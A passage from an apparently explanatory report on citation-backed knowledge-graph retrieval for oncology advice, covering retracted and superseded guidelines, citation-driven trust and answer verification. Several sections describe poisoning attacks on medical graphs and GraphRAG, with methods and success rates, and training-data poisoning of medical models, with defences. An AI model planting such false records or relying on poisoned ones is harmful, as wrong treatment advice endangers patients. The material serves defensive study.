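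A record that reads "BRAF V600E, vemurafenib, sensitive, NCCN guideline" resembles a bare assertion more than a passage, because it names an authority and a conclusion but gives no reasons. If extraction has dropped the word "melanoma", the guideline's name probably makes the model more likely to recommend vemurafenib for colorectal cancer. Wrongly extracted warnings could likewise steer the model away from a suitable drug. In Zhou and colleagues' test, invented contraindications and exceptions were the most harmful kind of false statement, overturning 64.1% of correct answers.

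Ordinary code can add the guideline's name from the stored provenance, so the doctor can get a citation even if the model never sees the name. Hiding the name from the model would probably help most with bare records and little with detailed ones, since false medical statements without a source were almost as persuasive as those from an authority. Hiding it would also remove useful information if the name were the only sign of how strong or recent the evidence was. A builder could avoid this loss by withholding the name but keeping the date, evidence level, cancer type and line of therapy.

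Supplying the original passage and any conflicting records looks more promising. If the search returned the record of resistance in colorectal cancer, the model would have a reason to reject the melanoma finding for the BRAF patient. The software should also merge copies of the same fact before passing them to the model, so that an old recommendation doesn't gain weight through repetition.

None of these experiments used cancer graph records, so the size of the effect there is unknown. A hospital could measure it by preparing correct and altered versions of the same records, then giving them to the model with and without the guideline's name, and with and without the passage. The name would help the model only if it raised acceptance of correct records more than of altered ones.

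## Tampered, retracted and outdated sources

Even when the software works correctly, it can also cite a guideline or journal for a claim that is false or out of date. Someone may have planted or altered a document (tampering), a journal may have withdrawn a paper (retraction), or a newer guideline or approval may have replaced an older one (supersession).

Suppose a false abstract states that a drug works against a rare cancer. The software extracts the claim as a link in the graph, stores the abstract as its source, and retrieves the link when a doctor enters a matching patient's details. The model turns the link into a recommendation, which the software prints with the citation. The abstract exists, is relevant, supports the recommendation and shaped it, so a doctor who opens it will find the false claim better documented than one the model had made up.

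### False papers in a medical graph

Yang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Poisoning medical knowledge using large language models*, tested how far one false abstract could distort a graph that software had built from 3.8 million medical papers. The attacker used the graph to choose which missing link to fake, but did not alter the graph or the software directly. The attacker only had to get an abstract into the collection, for example by posting a fake paper on a preprint server, which hosts papers before peer review. The team then measured how a chosen drug ranked among 16,468 drugs for relevance to a chosen disease.

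Researchers use drug rankings from knowledge graphs to look for new uses of drugs. In one test, adding a single false link directly to the graph raised the share of promoted drugs in the top ten from 1.9% to 64.3%. A false abstract has to get through extraction first, but it still moved the promoted drug from the top 1,000 to the top ten for 71.3% of drug-disease pairs. This shows that the graph is easy to distort. It doesn't show whether a clinical tool would have recommended the drug, because no language model wrote a recommendation in the test.

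A graph built from preprints was easier to distort than one of the same size built from peer-reviewed papers. Larger graphs with more kinds of node were harder to distort. Rare and new drugs were more vulnerable, presumably because they have few genuine links to outweigh the false one. This is a problem for cancer care, where retrieval is likely to be most useful for rare mutations and recently approved drugs.

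Yang and colleagues also built a detector for false links. Its strictest setting weakened the attack but also discards more links, probably including genuine ones. GPT-4 was a poor substitute, since 78.2% of the false papers got past it even at a strict setting.

The risk depends on which sources a graph accepts. CIViC's editors must approve each evidence item, and a graph built only from NCCN guidelines would contain no preprints. Graphs that grow automatically from published papers, as CancerKG partly does, are more vulnerable to bad sources.

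### One false link, many wrong answers

A false link can do more damage than a false passage because many questions may depend on it. Suppose an attacker changes the link from previously treated BRAF V600E colorectal cancer to encorafenib plus cetuximab so that it points to the wrong drug. Answers to questions about drug choice, dose, side effects and monitoring could then all describe that drug, although the attacker wrote nothing about doses or side effects.

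*GraphRAG under Fire* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested attacks of this kind on Microsoft's GraphRAG and a lighter alternative called LightRAG, both running GPT-4o-mini. The attacker could add text to the document collection but could not see the other documents or the graph.

In a test on about 300 medical questions, an older attack that plants a wrong answer to each question separately succeeded 69.5% of the time against text retrieval, 58.9% against GraphRAG and 56.8% against LightRAG. The graph helped in two ways. The model sometimes dropped the false statement during extraction, or kept the accurate version when it received both. The search also favoured well-connected nodes, and the planted text tended to produce isolated ones. *KEPo* (2026) likewise found that older attacks leave fragments that rank low in a graph search.

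When Liang and colleagues instead planted false links that several questions shared, the attack's success rate rose to 83.5% against GraphRAG and 78.6% against LightRAG. Any wrong answer counted as a success, so these figures may include questions the systems would have got wrong anyway. But the attack also produced a wrong answer chosen in advance for 73.8% of the medical questions, which is unlikely to happen by accident.

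*A Few Words Can Distort Graphs* (2025) considers an attacker who can edit documents already in the collection, which requires more access. Changing less than 0.05% of the text cut the accuracy of a graph system's answers from 95% to 50%. A hospital could detect such edits by comparing its stored documents with the publishers' copies, but this would not expose a paper that was false when published.

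*Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026), a paper on building regulations, reviews this research and concludes that a graph adds a second target for attackers rather than a second barrier against them. It also points out that the attacks' success percentages can't be compared, because each attack has its own test set and definition of success.

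### Which defences worked

Most of the defences Liang and colleagues tried barely helped. On the medical questions, rewording the question lowered the attack's success rate by 2.9 percentage points, and letting the model use its own knowledge lowered it by 5.8. Checking whether three answers followed the same reasoning stopped roughly 10% of attacks. Software that looked for unnatural wording did little better than chance at detecting false text written by GPT-4o.

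Trust scores did much better. The team labelled each passage with a score for its source, 5 out of 5 for clean sources and 3 out of 5 for questionable ones. This cut the attack's success rate from 89.2% to 45.7% on a set of general-knowledge questions. However, the team assumed that the defender already knew which sources were questionable. A hospital can reasonably rate an FDA notice above an unknown preprint, but the scores would not help if a false paper got into a respected journal.

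Two studies of medical retrieval suggest that false documents can do harm even in systems that don't use a knowledge graph. *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (2025) put accurate and false documents into prompts for 49 health questions. The false documents substantially reduced the answers' agreement with medical consensus, though less so for questions about COVID-19. The paper suggests that later training had made the models more resistant to COVID misinformation. Models are unlikely to have had similar training on a new cancer drug.

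*Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes attacks that alter the radiology reports a system retrieves. In one example, the attack changes a normal chest X-ray report to say that the heart is mildly enlarged. A reader would have little reason to question such a modest finding.

### Screening answers against a knowledge graph

An attacker can also corrupt the model's training data by getting false text into the data that developers collect, without needing access to the finished model. AHRQ PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), from a US government patient-safety service, summarises a *Nature Medicine* study in which Alber, Yang and colleagues simulated such an attack by planting false medical information in a popular training dataset. According to NYU Langone, where the team works,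 corrupting as little as 0.001% of the data significantly increased the risk of medical harm, and popular open-source benchmarks failed to detect the corrupted models.

Provenance doesn't help here, because the false claim comes from the model's memory and not from a stored document. Alber and colleagues therefore compared the models' answers with a biomedical knowledge graph. This screen caught 91.9% of harmful content, according to Halfacree's *Don't Trust Doctor LLM*. The figure doesn't include false alarms, which matter just as much in a clinic, since a screen that flagged every answer would catch all harmful content but be useless.

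Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Automated Fact-Checking for Medical LLM Responses with Knowledge Graphs*, examined the general method with a system called FAITH:

1. GPT-4o splits an answer into claims, each with a subject, a relation and an object, such as "dry cough is a symptom of bronchiectasis".
2. Software matches the subject and object to nodes in the graph.
3. It finds the shortest path between the two nodes.
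4. It scores the claim by how well the path's links agree with the stated relation, how general the nodes along the path are, and how closely the relations are associated elsewhere in the graph.

The measure of agreement is an average of cosine similarities. For a path with $m$ links $r_1, \dots, r_m$ and a claim with the relation $\hat r$, it is

$$S = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\cos(r_i, \hat r)$$

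This is meant to separate relations such as "indication" and "contraindication". But language models often give words with opposite meanings similar vectors because those words appear in similar sentences, so a contradiction may not always get a low score.

FAITH's scores had a correlation of 0.696 with clinicians' ratings, the highest of any automatic method tested. It was less good at finding the most incorrect claim in each flawed answer by GPT-4o or Llama 3.1, as marked by clinicians, with a precision of 0.65 and a recall of 0.59. The marked claim was among FAITH's five lowest-scoring claims 83.6% of the time, so the system may be more useful for directing reviewers to likely errors than for blocking answers automatically.

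This kind of screen can't catch some errors. If the graph lacks one of the terms in a claim, which could easily happen with a new drug, FAITH labels the claim unverifiable and leaves it out of the score. It also can't check a claim that GPT-4o failed to extract. A claim with only three parts has no place for the line of therapy or the patient's mutation, so "encorafenib with cetuximab treats colorectal cancer" could pass even if the patient's tumour has no BRAF mutation.

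The screen also depends on an accurate graph. FAITH performed worse when the team deleted 20% of the nodes or added 20% more links at random. If a system screened its answers against the same graph it retrieved from, it would accept an answer based on a planted link. The screening graph therefore needs different sources. It must also be kept up to date, or the screen will flag correct advice based on a new approval.

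### Retracted papers in AI answers

A journal retracts a paper when it finds serious problems after publication. The retraction notice on the journal's website does not change the copy of the paper's claims in the graph.

Language models can't be relied on to identify retracted papers from their training alone. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three models without web search the titles and abstracts of 161 prominent retracted papers. All had been retracted early enough that the retractions could have appeared in the models' training data. GPT OSS 120B wrongly described 82% of the papers as not retracted, Gemma 3 27B 84%, and DeepSeek R1 70B 88%. The reason given was often that the abstract did not mention a retraction. False alarms were rare, at about 0.1% of answers about sound papers.

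Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* describes an earlier test in which ChatGPT assessed 217 papers that journals had retracted or critics had flagged. None of its 6,510 assessments mentioned a retraction or concern.

Search tools have more opportunity to find a retraction notice, but *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature* (Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues, 2026) reports that they often missed it. Between June and September 2025, the team asked nine free tools about 15 retracted papers, only one of them about cancer. The tools had to give an overview of the topic, list relevant papers, summarise the retracted paper, and say whether and why the journal had retracted it. ChatGPT 5 did best, with all five answers correct for eight papers. Three research tools (SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus) did so for none, perhaps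 because the databases they rely on are slow to add retractions. OpenEvidence, tested separately, got everything right for two of 13 papers, according to the team's preprint.

The evidence from oncology is thin, and accounts of it conflict. Labenbacher and colleagues write that in a study by Gu and colleagues, more than 70% of ChatGPT's answers referred to retracted oncology papers without a warning. An article from *MIT Technology Review*, reposted by beSpacific, gives counts for the same study that are too low to produce that rate. It reports that GPT-4o answered questions based on 21 retracted papers on medical imaging, referred to retracted papers in five cases and advised caution in three.

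*AI misuse of retracted literature* asked one question about each of 93 retracted papers on stem cells. ChatGPT-4o based its answer on a retracted paper 74 times, Grok 3 did so 53 times and DeepSeek once. DeepSeek's low count doesn't show that it recognised the retractions, because it may not have found the papers.

Opening the source may reveal a retraction that the answer leaves out. MSK Library's *Retractions, AI, and the Risks of Biomedical Misinformation* describes a case in which the research tool Elicit linked to a copy of a paper with a retraction stamp on every page. A reader who saw only a summary could have missed the retraction.

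A graph system can handle retractions without the language model. Each fact's provenance should include the paper's permanent identifier. Software can then check these identifiers daily against the Retraction Watch database and PubMed's retraction notices. When it finds a match, it should withdraw every link that rests only on that paper, lower the evidence level of links that also have other sources, and rewrite any community summary that used the paper. The claim behind a withdrawn link may still be true, but the retracted paper no longer supports it.

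Retracted findings can also reach the graph through a guideline. If the graph lists only the guideline as the source, the daily check will miss the retraction. To catch it, the software would also need to check the guideline's references, which can number in the hundreds. Any retracted reference should go to a human reviewer, since the recommendation may also rest on other trials.

### When a guideline drops a drug

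Outdated sources are far more common than fraudulent or retracted ones. They are also hard to notice, because an outdated recommendation often comes with evidence that was convincing at the time, as *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (2026) points out. One of its examples concerns urothelial cancer, the most common kind of bladder cancer. In 2024, the European Association of Urology recommended considering sacituzumab govitecan, an antibody that delivers chemotherapy. The association's 2025 guideline removed its recommendations for the drug, which had lost its FDA approval for urothelial cancer.

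Suppose a doctor enters the details of a patient with this cancer on 1 July 2025. A system that has only the 2024 guideline will recommend the drug and cite the guideline accurately. Adding the 2025 guideline may not fix this, because the new edition no longer recommends the drug and so may not produce a record that conflicts with the old one. A search will still find the 2024 recommendation. The software has to compare the two editions to detect that the recommendation was dropped.

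| State of the graph | Record for the drug in urothelial cancer | Result on 1 July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 edition only | "Consider", no end date | Recommends the drug, citing EAU 2024 |
| 2025 edition added without a comparison | "Consider", no end date | Recommends the drug, citing EAU 2024 |
| 2025 edition added and compared with 2024 | "Consider", ended in 2025; removed after loss of FDA approval | Reports that the EAU dropped the drug |

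Each record therefore needs a start date $a$ and an end date $b$. On date $t$, the system should treat the record as current only if

$$a \le t < b$$

A record counts as current until someone enters an end date. The dates should come from the publisher, not from the text of a document, because some attacks on graphs present false claims as updates. The end date for sacituzumab govitecan should apply only to urothelial cancer, because the drug is still approved for some breast cancers and ending every record that names it would remove good advice.

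Deleting the old record would be riskier than marking it as ended. A model trained before the change might recommend the drug from memory, and retrieval would return nothing to contradict it. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026) uses a format that would suit a graph, storing the current and earlier recommendations together, along with the original passages and a summary of what changed.

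A retrieval system can handle new advice more easily than removed advice. Version 1.2025 of the NCCN thyroid guideline added that radiotherapy, drug treatment or treatment before surgery may be the best first step for some patients whose cancer has invaded nearby organs or is progressing rapidly. Version 5.2024 had no explicit instruction for these patients. Loading the new version creates a record that the search can find, but the model still has to apply it correctly. *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (2026) classifies the ways a model can get a revision wrong, such as keeping the old advice, adopting only part of the change, or blending the two versions into a recommendation that neither contains.

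Few systems seem to check for outdated advice. *SentryLine* (2026), which describes a system for answering oncology questions from changing guidelines, states that no earlier clinical question-answering system detected superseded recommendations.

Even a perfect comparison of guideline editions would have caught the bladder cancer change late, because the 2024 guideline was still the latest one between the loss of FDA approval and the EAU's next edition. A feed of approval changes would have flagged the record sooner, but a retraction feed would have missed it because the change did not depend on a retraction. The approval feed also has to record which country each change applies to. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026) notes that approved drugs and care pathways often differ between health systems, and that models trained mostly on American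 medical texts may default to American practice.

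## How citations change what readers believe and check

A doctor who sees "NCCN guideline" beside a recommendation may trust it more without opening the guideline. If recommendations with that citation are not correspondingly more likely to be right, the extra trust is unearned credibility.

### How much trust a citation justifies

Bayes' rule shows how far a piece of evidence should change a reader's confidence. Let $p$ be the share of all answers that are right. Let $r$ be the share of right answers that have some feature, such as a citation, and $w$ the share of wrong answers that have it. The chance that an answer with the feature is right is

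$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{feature}) = \frac{p\,r}{p\,r + (1-p)\,w}$$

A system that prints stored provenance attaches a citation to every recommendation, right or wrong, so $r$ and $w$ are both 1. Whenever $r$ equals $w$, the formula gives $p$, and the presence of a citation is no evidence of whether the answer is right.

Checking whether the source supports the answer can tell the reader more. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that 85% of answers are right, and that 80% of the right answers pass the check but only 40% of the wrong ones do. Then the chance that an answer is right after passing is

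$$\frac{0.85 \times 0.80}{0.85 \times 0.80 + 0.15 \times 0.40} = \frac{0.68}{0.74} \approx 0.92$$

Out of 100 answers, 74 would pass the check, and six of those would be wrong. An answer that fails still has a 65% chance of being right.

These invented numbers are close to real ones from dermatology. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had three physicians judge the citations for each of 192 exam-style questions. The system's answer was right 92.9% of the time when most of the physicians thought at least one citation supported it, and 65.8% of the time otherwise. Working back from these percentages gives the share of answers that most of the physicians judged to be supported, which was about 85% for right answers and 46% for wrong ones.

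Checking a citation against its source is less useful when wrong answers pass nearly as often as right ones. This is likely when the mistake concerns the patient. For example, if an answer cites a melanoma trial for the sentence "vemurafenib shrinks tumours with BRAF V600E", a doctor who compares only the sentence with the trial will accept it even when the patient has colorectal cancer.

### Trust among the general public

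Ding and colleagues measured how much citations increase people's trust in an answer. Each of their 303 participants rated ten ChatGPT-4 answers from 1 (least trusting) to 10. The average was 7.73 for answers without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five could easily be chance. The increase over no citations is real but small, at less than a fifth of a standard deviation.

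The experimenters added the links only after ChatGPT had answered, so any extra trust was justified only for people who checked the source and found that it supported the answer.

The paper's best-known claim is that trust rose even when the citations were random, but the evidence for this is weaker than the abstract suggests. After adjustment for age, education, politics and other characteristics, relevant citations raised the trust rating by 0.394 points compared with no citations. Random citations scored 0.268 points below relevant ones, which is only 0.126 points above no citations. Judging by the group sizes and published standard errors, the margin of error on that last difference is roughly 0.2 points either way, so the true effect could be zero. The margin is probably even larger, because the analysis treated about 3,000 ratings as independent although each person gave ten of them.

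Ding and colleagues directly compared answers with random citations to answers with no citations, but included only the randomly cited answers whose citations participants had checked. Those answers averaged 7.55, which was not significantly different from the 7.73 for answers with no citations.

Participants in this experiment "checked" a citation by moving the mouse over its number, which displayed the web address. They did this for 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations, or 9.8%. About 42% of the people who saw citations checked at least one. The share was 58% among those who saw five citations and 25% among those who saw one, though the mouse is also more likely to pass over a row of five numbers by accident. People presumably opened and read sources less often than they checked citations in this way.

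People who checked citations gave lower ratings. Ding and colleagues interpret checking as a sign that these people already distrusted the answer, but looking at the citation's address may itself have lowered the rating. The experiment can't separate the two explanations. Surprisingly, participants who checked a random citation did not trust the chatbot's next answers any less.

Li and Aral's larger experiment gives clearer evidence on bad references. Among 4,927 US adults, reference links raised trust in Google's AI answers by 0.091 points on a seven-point scale, and it made no difference whether the links were valid, broken or invented. This effect is also small and varied by topic. It was significant for questions about inflation, police oversight and jobs lost to AI, but not for the two closest to medicine, on universal healthcare and adult vaccine schedules. People who saw references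 also clicked more and spent longer on the results, so the links encouraged some scrutiny as well as trust.

Neither experiment provides much evidence about oncologists. Ding's participants could ask about anything, from politics to trivia, and nothing depended on their ratings. An oncologist has to act on the answer and can often compare it with years of experience, which should make a citation matter less. But oncologists know which guidelines and journals their colleagues respect, so "NCCN" may impress them more than a bare number in brackets impressed the public. Busy doctors may also check citations even less often than the paid volunteers did.

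### An experiment in which sources helped

Unlike those two experiments, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) compared right answers with wrong ones. The researchers gave 308 US adults difficult questions with two possible answers, such as whether lungs or skin contain a higher percentage of water. A fictional AI called Theta supplied a right or wrong answer, with or without an explanation and with or without three links. The team prepared all the responses in advance so it could vary each feature separately.

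The table shows how often people gave the same answer as Theta.

| Theta's response included | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

People agreed more with wrong answers than with right ones in the first row because the team had deliberately chosen questions that most people get wrong. Adding sources raised agreement with right answers by about 6 points and lowered agreement with wrong ones by 10. The gain in telling right answers from wrong ones is therefore

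$$D = (73.4 - 68.2) - (67.2 - 78.2) = 16.2 \text{ points}$$

Adding sources produced a smaller gain, 7.6 points, when Theta also gave an explanation. Unlike sources, explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers, and the increase for wrong answers was 4.6 points.

This is the best evidence that citations can work as intended, with the major caveat that the sources were good. The team found that all of them were real and relevant, and that they tended to be accurate even when Theta's answer was wrong. A reader who opened a link beside a wrong answer would often find the right one. In the BRAF example, by contrast, the melanoma trial seems to confirm the mistake.

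Most participants (189 of 308) never clicked on a source, and participants clicked no more often when Theta was wrong than when it was right. When Theta was wrong, most people who clicked still gave the wrong answer, though 37.0% of them got it right, compared with 24.2% of those who saw links but didn't click. This difference may simply be because careful people were more likely to click.

Sources also raised people's confidence even when the answer was wrong. Among people who received a wrong answer without an explanation, average confidence in their final choice was 4.92 out of 7 without sources and 5.43 with them, although sources made people less likely to accept a wrong answer.

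### Medical explanations without citations

Writers sometimes use the results of several medical experiments on explanations as evidence about citations. Unlike an explanation, which gives reasons in the model's own words, a citation points to a document that the model did not write and that the reader can use to test those reasons. The experiments show how readily people accept plausible medical text, but adding a citation could make them more or less likely to accept it.

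In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 111 medical students to three groups of 37. All the students answered 25 questions in the style of the US licensing exam. One group saw no explanations, one saw correct AI explanations and one saw misleading AI explanations. According to Solan's *Study* (2026), a news report on the trial, accuracy was 21% without explanations, 23% with correct ones and 9% with misleading ones. The gain from correct explanations was not significant.

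Misleading explanations also led students to particular mistakes. About 70% of the wrong answers from students given misleading explanations were the option the explanation supported, compared with 25% of the wrong answers from students given no explanation. Either kind of explanation raised confidence by about half a point on a three-point scale. Students given correct explanations were more confident when they were right than when they were wrong, but those given misleading explanations were about equally confident either way.

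The trial probably overstates the danger for practising doctors. The students had not yet begun their main clinical training, and 21% is about what guessing would achieve on questions with five options. They had little knowledge to help them resist a bad explanation, or perhaps to use a good one. The explanations were also entirely right or entirely wrong, whereas real answers often mix the two. An editorial on the trial, *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence* (Ong, Sui and colleagues, 2026), contrasts it with a survey of 372 senior students who used AI under supervision for a year. In the survey, students who used AI more tended to report higher AI literacy, and those who reported higher AI literacy tended to have higher critical thinking scores. Both findings could be right, because the two studies measured very different things.

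People without medical training are in a similar position to those students. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, recruited 300 members of the public for three experiments with answers from GPT-3, a now very old model. Four physicians had sorted the answers by accuracy. In the experiment where participants did not know who had written each answer, they called 87% of the low-accuracy AI answers valid, compared with 81% of the answers from real doctors and 95% of the high-accuracy AI answers. People can evidently overtrust a language model's medical advice even when it cites no source, so adding a citation may have limited room to raise their trust further.

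Physicians in the same study had the opposite bias. Those who knew which answers came from AI rated them as less accurate, weaker and less complete than the doctors' answers, while a separate group who didn't know found no significant difference. A citation to a respected guideline might help overcome this bias, which would be useful when the AI is right.

### How expertise changes the effect

Expertise seems to protect people from bad explanations. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study led by Orson Xu, published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, in which nearly 800 people used an AI tool to diagnose skin conditions. Explanations from a language model improved laypeople's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and reduced it by about 21% when the AI was wrong. Primary care physicians' accuracy held steady even when the tool gave a convincing argument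 for a wrong diagnosis. Medical students deferred to wrong advice more than experienced doctors did.

Physicians deferred more to the AI when they saw its suggestion before forming their own view, and most when the explanation came first. A tool that displays its recommendation as soon as the doctor enters a case gives the doctor no time to form a view beforehand.

Other studies disagree about how well doctors resist wrong AI advice. In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, which tested ear diagnoses with invented AI advice, wrong suggestions lowered overall accuracy but did not mislead the most experienced physicians. By contrast, *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (Wagner and Schlippe, 2026) surveyed 33 physicians and found that half trusted false AI diagnoses across the explanation methods tested. *AI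 Consilium* (2026) summarises a 2023 experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice reduced clinicians' diagnostic accuracy, and visual explanations did not remove the harm. It also describes work by Umerenkov and colleagues in which written explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though these contained a fair number of errors.

Much of the disagreement may come from differences between the tasks. A family doctor has seen many infected ears and can recognise a wrong diagnosis, but few oncologists have treated many patients with any one rare mutation. When a recommendation concerns a drug approved last month, an oncologist with 20 years of experience could be in much the same position as a junior doctor. Oncologists are also most likely to consult the tool in such cases.

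Telling doctors to be careful is not a reliable remedy. *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems* describes an attempt to make physicians adjust their trust in an AI's list of possible diagnoses. The attempt did not improve their accuracy, and they overestimated the AI's accuracy by about 30%. Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested a general warning with medical students and found that it didn't work.

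### What doctors do with cited answers

The study by Chanda and colleagues comes closest to a cancer clinic, because its participants were doctors who read the cited passages. Forty-six physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone. They then saw the answer from CORA, a text retrieval system running Llama-4 Scout, along with passages from guidelines and a textbook. They judged whether each passage supported CORA's answer and could then change their own.

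Their average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. No group reconsidered the questions without help, so some of the improvement may have come from the second attempt.

The risk appears in cases where the doctor and CORA disagreed and one of them was right. For those cases, the table's middle column shows how often doctors switched to CORA's right answer, and the last column shows how often they gave up their own right answer.

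| Doctor's judgement of the citations | CORA right, doctor wrong | CORA wrong, doctor right |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supports CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 15 of 23 (65%) |
| None supports it | 17 of 50 (34%) | 2 of 25 (8%) |

Doctors who had the right answer gave it up about two thirds of the time when a citation seemed to support a wrong one, nearly as often as they accepted good advice. Without such a citation, they almost never gave it up.

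Deferring in those cases would usually have helped, because CORA was right in 121 of the 144 disagreements where a citation seemed supportive (84%). But CORA was also right in 50 of the 75 disagreements without a supportive citation (67%). The chance that CORA was right was therefore 17 percentage points higher when a citation seemed supportive, while the share of doctors who changed their answers rose from 25% to 75%. The doctors seem to have given the citations too much weight, though treating 67% as too low to act on would be reasonable if a wrong change could seriously harm a patient.

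The figures for wrong advice come from only 48 decisions, and the 95% interval for how often doctors kept a right answer when a citation seemed to support the wrong advice is 17% to 53%. The experiment also did not vary the citations. Doctors judged the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so some may have found the answer convincing first and then read the passage generously. Chanda and colleagues describe the results as observational for this reason.

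In some ways, the doctors had better conditions for catching errors than they would have in a clinic. They committed to their own answer first, which Xu's study suggests reduces deference. The software highlighted the relevant sentences and made them judge every passage, while a doctor using an ordinary tool can ignore the citations. The team also hid the names of the guidelines and textbook, so the results show the effect of the text alone. The doctors might have deferred more if they had seen the name "NCCN".

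No trial appears to have shown clinicians the same recommendations and varied only the citations. Chanda and colleagues call for experiments that pair right and wrong recommendations with supporting evidence, contradictory evidence, evidence that only matches the topic, or no citation. For oncology, evidence that only matches the topic is the most important of these to test, because a trial of the right drug and mutation in the wrong cancer is easy to mistake for support. Another group could see the same passages with and without the guideline's name, which would separate the effect of the evidence from that of the NCCN's reputation.

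### How one reader's check can help others

Citations can be useful even when few readers check them, because one person who opens a source can protect people who never do. If a doctor notices that the graph's link from BRAF V600E to vemurafenib comes from a melanoma trial and reports it, a curator can correct the link, which improves every later answer that uses it. Without a citation, the doctor couldn't easily have traced the mistake to that trial.

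Suppose that a share $c$ of readers open the source, and that a share $d$ of those notice the error and report it. If readers act independently, the chance that at least one of $n$ readers reports it is

$$1 - (1 - cd)^n$$

If $c$ is 10%, close to the checking rate that Ding and colleagues measured, and half of those who check notice and report the error, each reader has a 5% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one of 50 readers reports it is then about 92%, but on average 19 readers would see the wrong answer before the first report.

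Real readers would probably do worse than this. An error that fools one specialist is likely to fool others with the same training, so their checks are not independent. A doctor who notices a mistake may also ignore the answer without reporting it, and a report does nothing unless somebody at the company or hospital acts on it. The argument works best for common treatments, where many doctors see the same link within days. A link about a rare mutation might have only a few readers a year, so it could stay wrong for a long time.

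Shared checking also can't catch an error that appears only in one patient's answer. If a model recommends trastuzumab for someone whose cancer has already progressed on it, the graph may be correct and no other doctor will see the recommendation, so the people treating that patient have to catch the error themselves.

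## Checks that test a citation, and what regulators require

Other doctors can't catch an error that appears in only one patient's answer, so the software should test every answer before showing it. A claim would go through six steps:

1. The source exists and is current.
2. The quoted passage is in the source.
3. The passage supports the sentence.
4. The patient meets the source's conditions.
5. A further search finds no stronger or conflicting evidence.
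6. If a check fails and the software can't fix the answer, it makes no recommendation.

An invented patient has newly diagnosed, untreated metastatic colorectal cancer with a BRAF V600E mutation. The system recommends encorafenib with cetuximab, citing the BEACON trial report for response rates of 20% with the combination and 2% in the control group. The figures are right, but everyone in BEACON had already had at least one treatment for metastatic disease.

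### From a real source to a supported sentence

The first check uses ordinary code, not a language model, to look up the document's identifier and compare it with retraction lists and the publisher's current edition. Once the feeds are in place, this takes almost no resources per answer. Stored provenance makes the check easy to pass, and Hu and colleagues report almost no invalid citations for their diabetes system. The same system had a precision of only 81.6% against the retrieved evidence, so most of its remaining problems were ones this check doesn't detect. The BEACON report passes because a newer trial doesn't invalidate an older report.

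For the second check, the model has to quote the passage it relies on, and code searches the document for those words. This also takes little computing, and six of the seven recent models tabulated earlier supplied such quotes for nearly all their claims. However, an exact quote can still stop just before an exclusion. In the invented case, the sentence with the two response rates is in the report, so the quote passes.

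The third check takes judgement, so developers usually give it to a second language model. In the SourceCheckup study, GPT-4 agreed with the majority of three doctors on 88.0% of the claim-source pairs they judged, about as often as the doctors agreed with one another. The check requires a model call for every pair. If the same model writes the answer and judges it, it may also make the same mistake both times. In this example, the judge would correctly pass the sentence because the report contains both figures.

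When a sentence fails the third check, the software can ask for a longer quote, narrow the sentence to fit the source, or look for a different source. Narrowing is the safest repair because it changes the claim to match the evidence. Looking for a different source to support the same claim can miss evidence against it. A repaired sentence therefore has to go through all the checks again.

The invented recommendation is still poor advice for this patient, even though it needs no correction at this stage. Its source is real, its quote is exact, and the source fully supports it.

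### Comparing the source's patients with this one

The fourth check lists the source's conditions and compares each with the patient's record. BEACON has at least three: metastatic colorectal cancer, a BRAF V600E mutation, and progression after one or two earlier therapies. Let each condition $c_i$ be 1 if the patient meets it, 0 if not, and ½ if the record doesn't show either. The result is the lowest value:

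$$\text{match} = \min(c_1, c_2, \dots, c_k)$$

A single 0 means the source doesn't fit, and a ½ with no 0 means someone has to find the missing fact. This patient has had no earlier therapy, so the result is 0.

The best evidence on how accurately models judge such conditions comes from software that matches patients to clinical trials. *A Review of Multi-Agent AI Systems for Biological and Clinical Data Analysis* describes TrialGPT, which compares a patient's description with each of a trial's entry criteria. In a manual evaluation of 1,015 patient-criterion pairs, it was right 87.3% of the time. The patients were synthetic, and real records are messier. Another system, OncoLLM, reached 63% accuracy per criterion in a retrospective test, according to *Agentic systems in computational pathology*, but the two tests are too different to compare directly.

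At 87.3%, the check would be better at catching a bad match than at approving a good one. One correct judgement, that the patient has had no earlier therapy, is enough to reject BEACON. To approve a source that does fit, the model has to get all three conditions right. If its errors are independent, the chance of that is

$$0.873^3 \approx 0.67$$

The check would then wrongly reject about a third of suitable sources with three conditions, or three quarters at 63% accuracy. Doctors might soon ignore such warnings.

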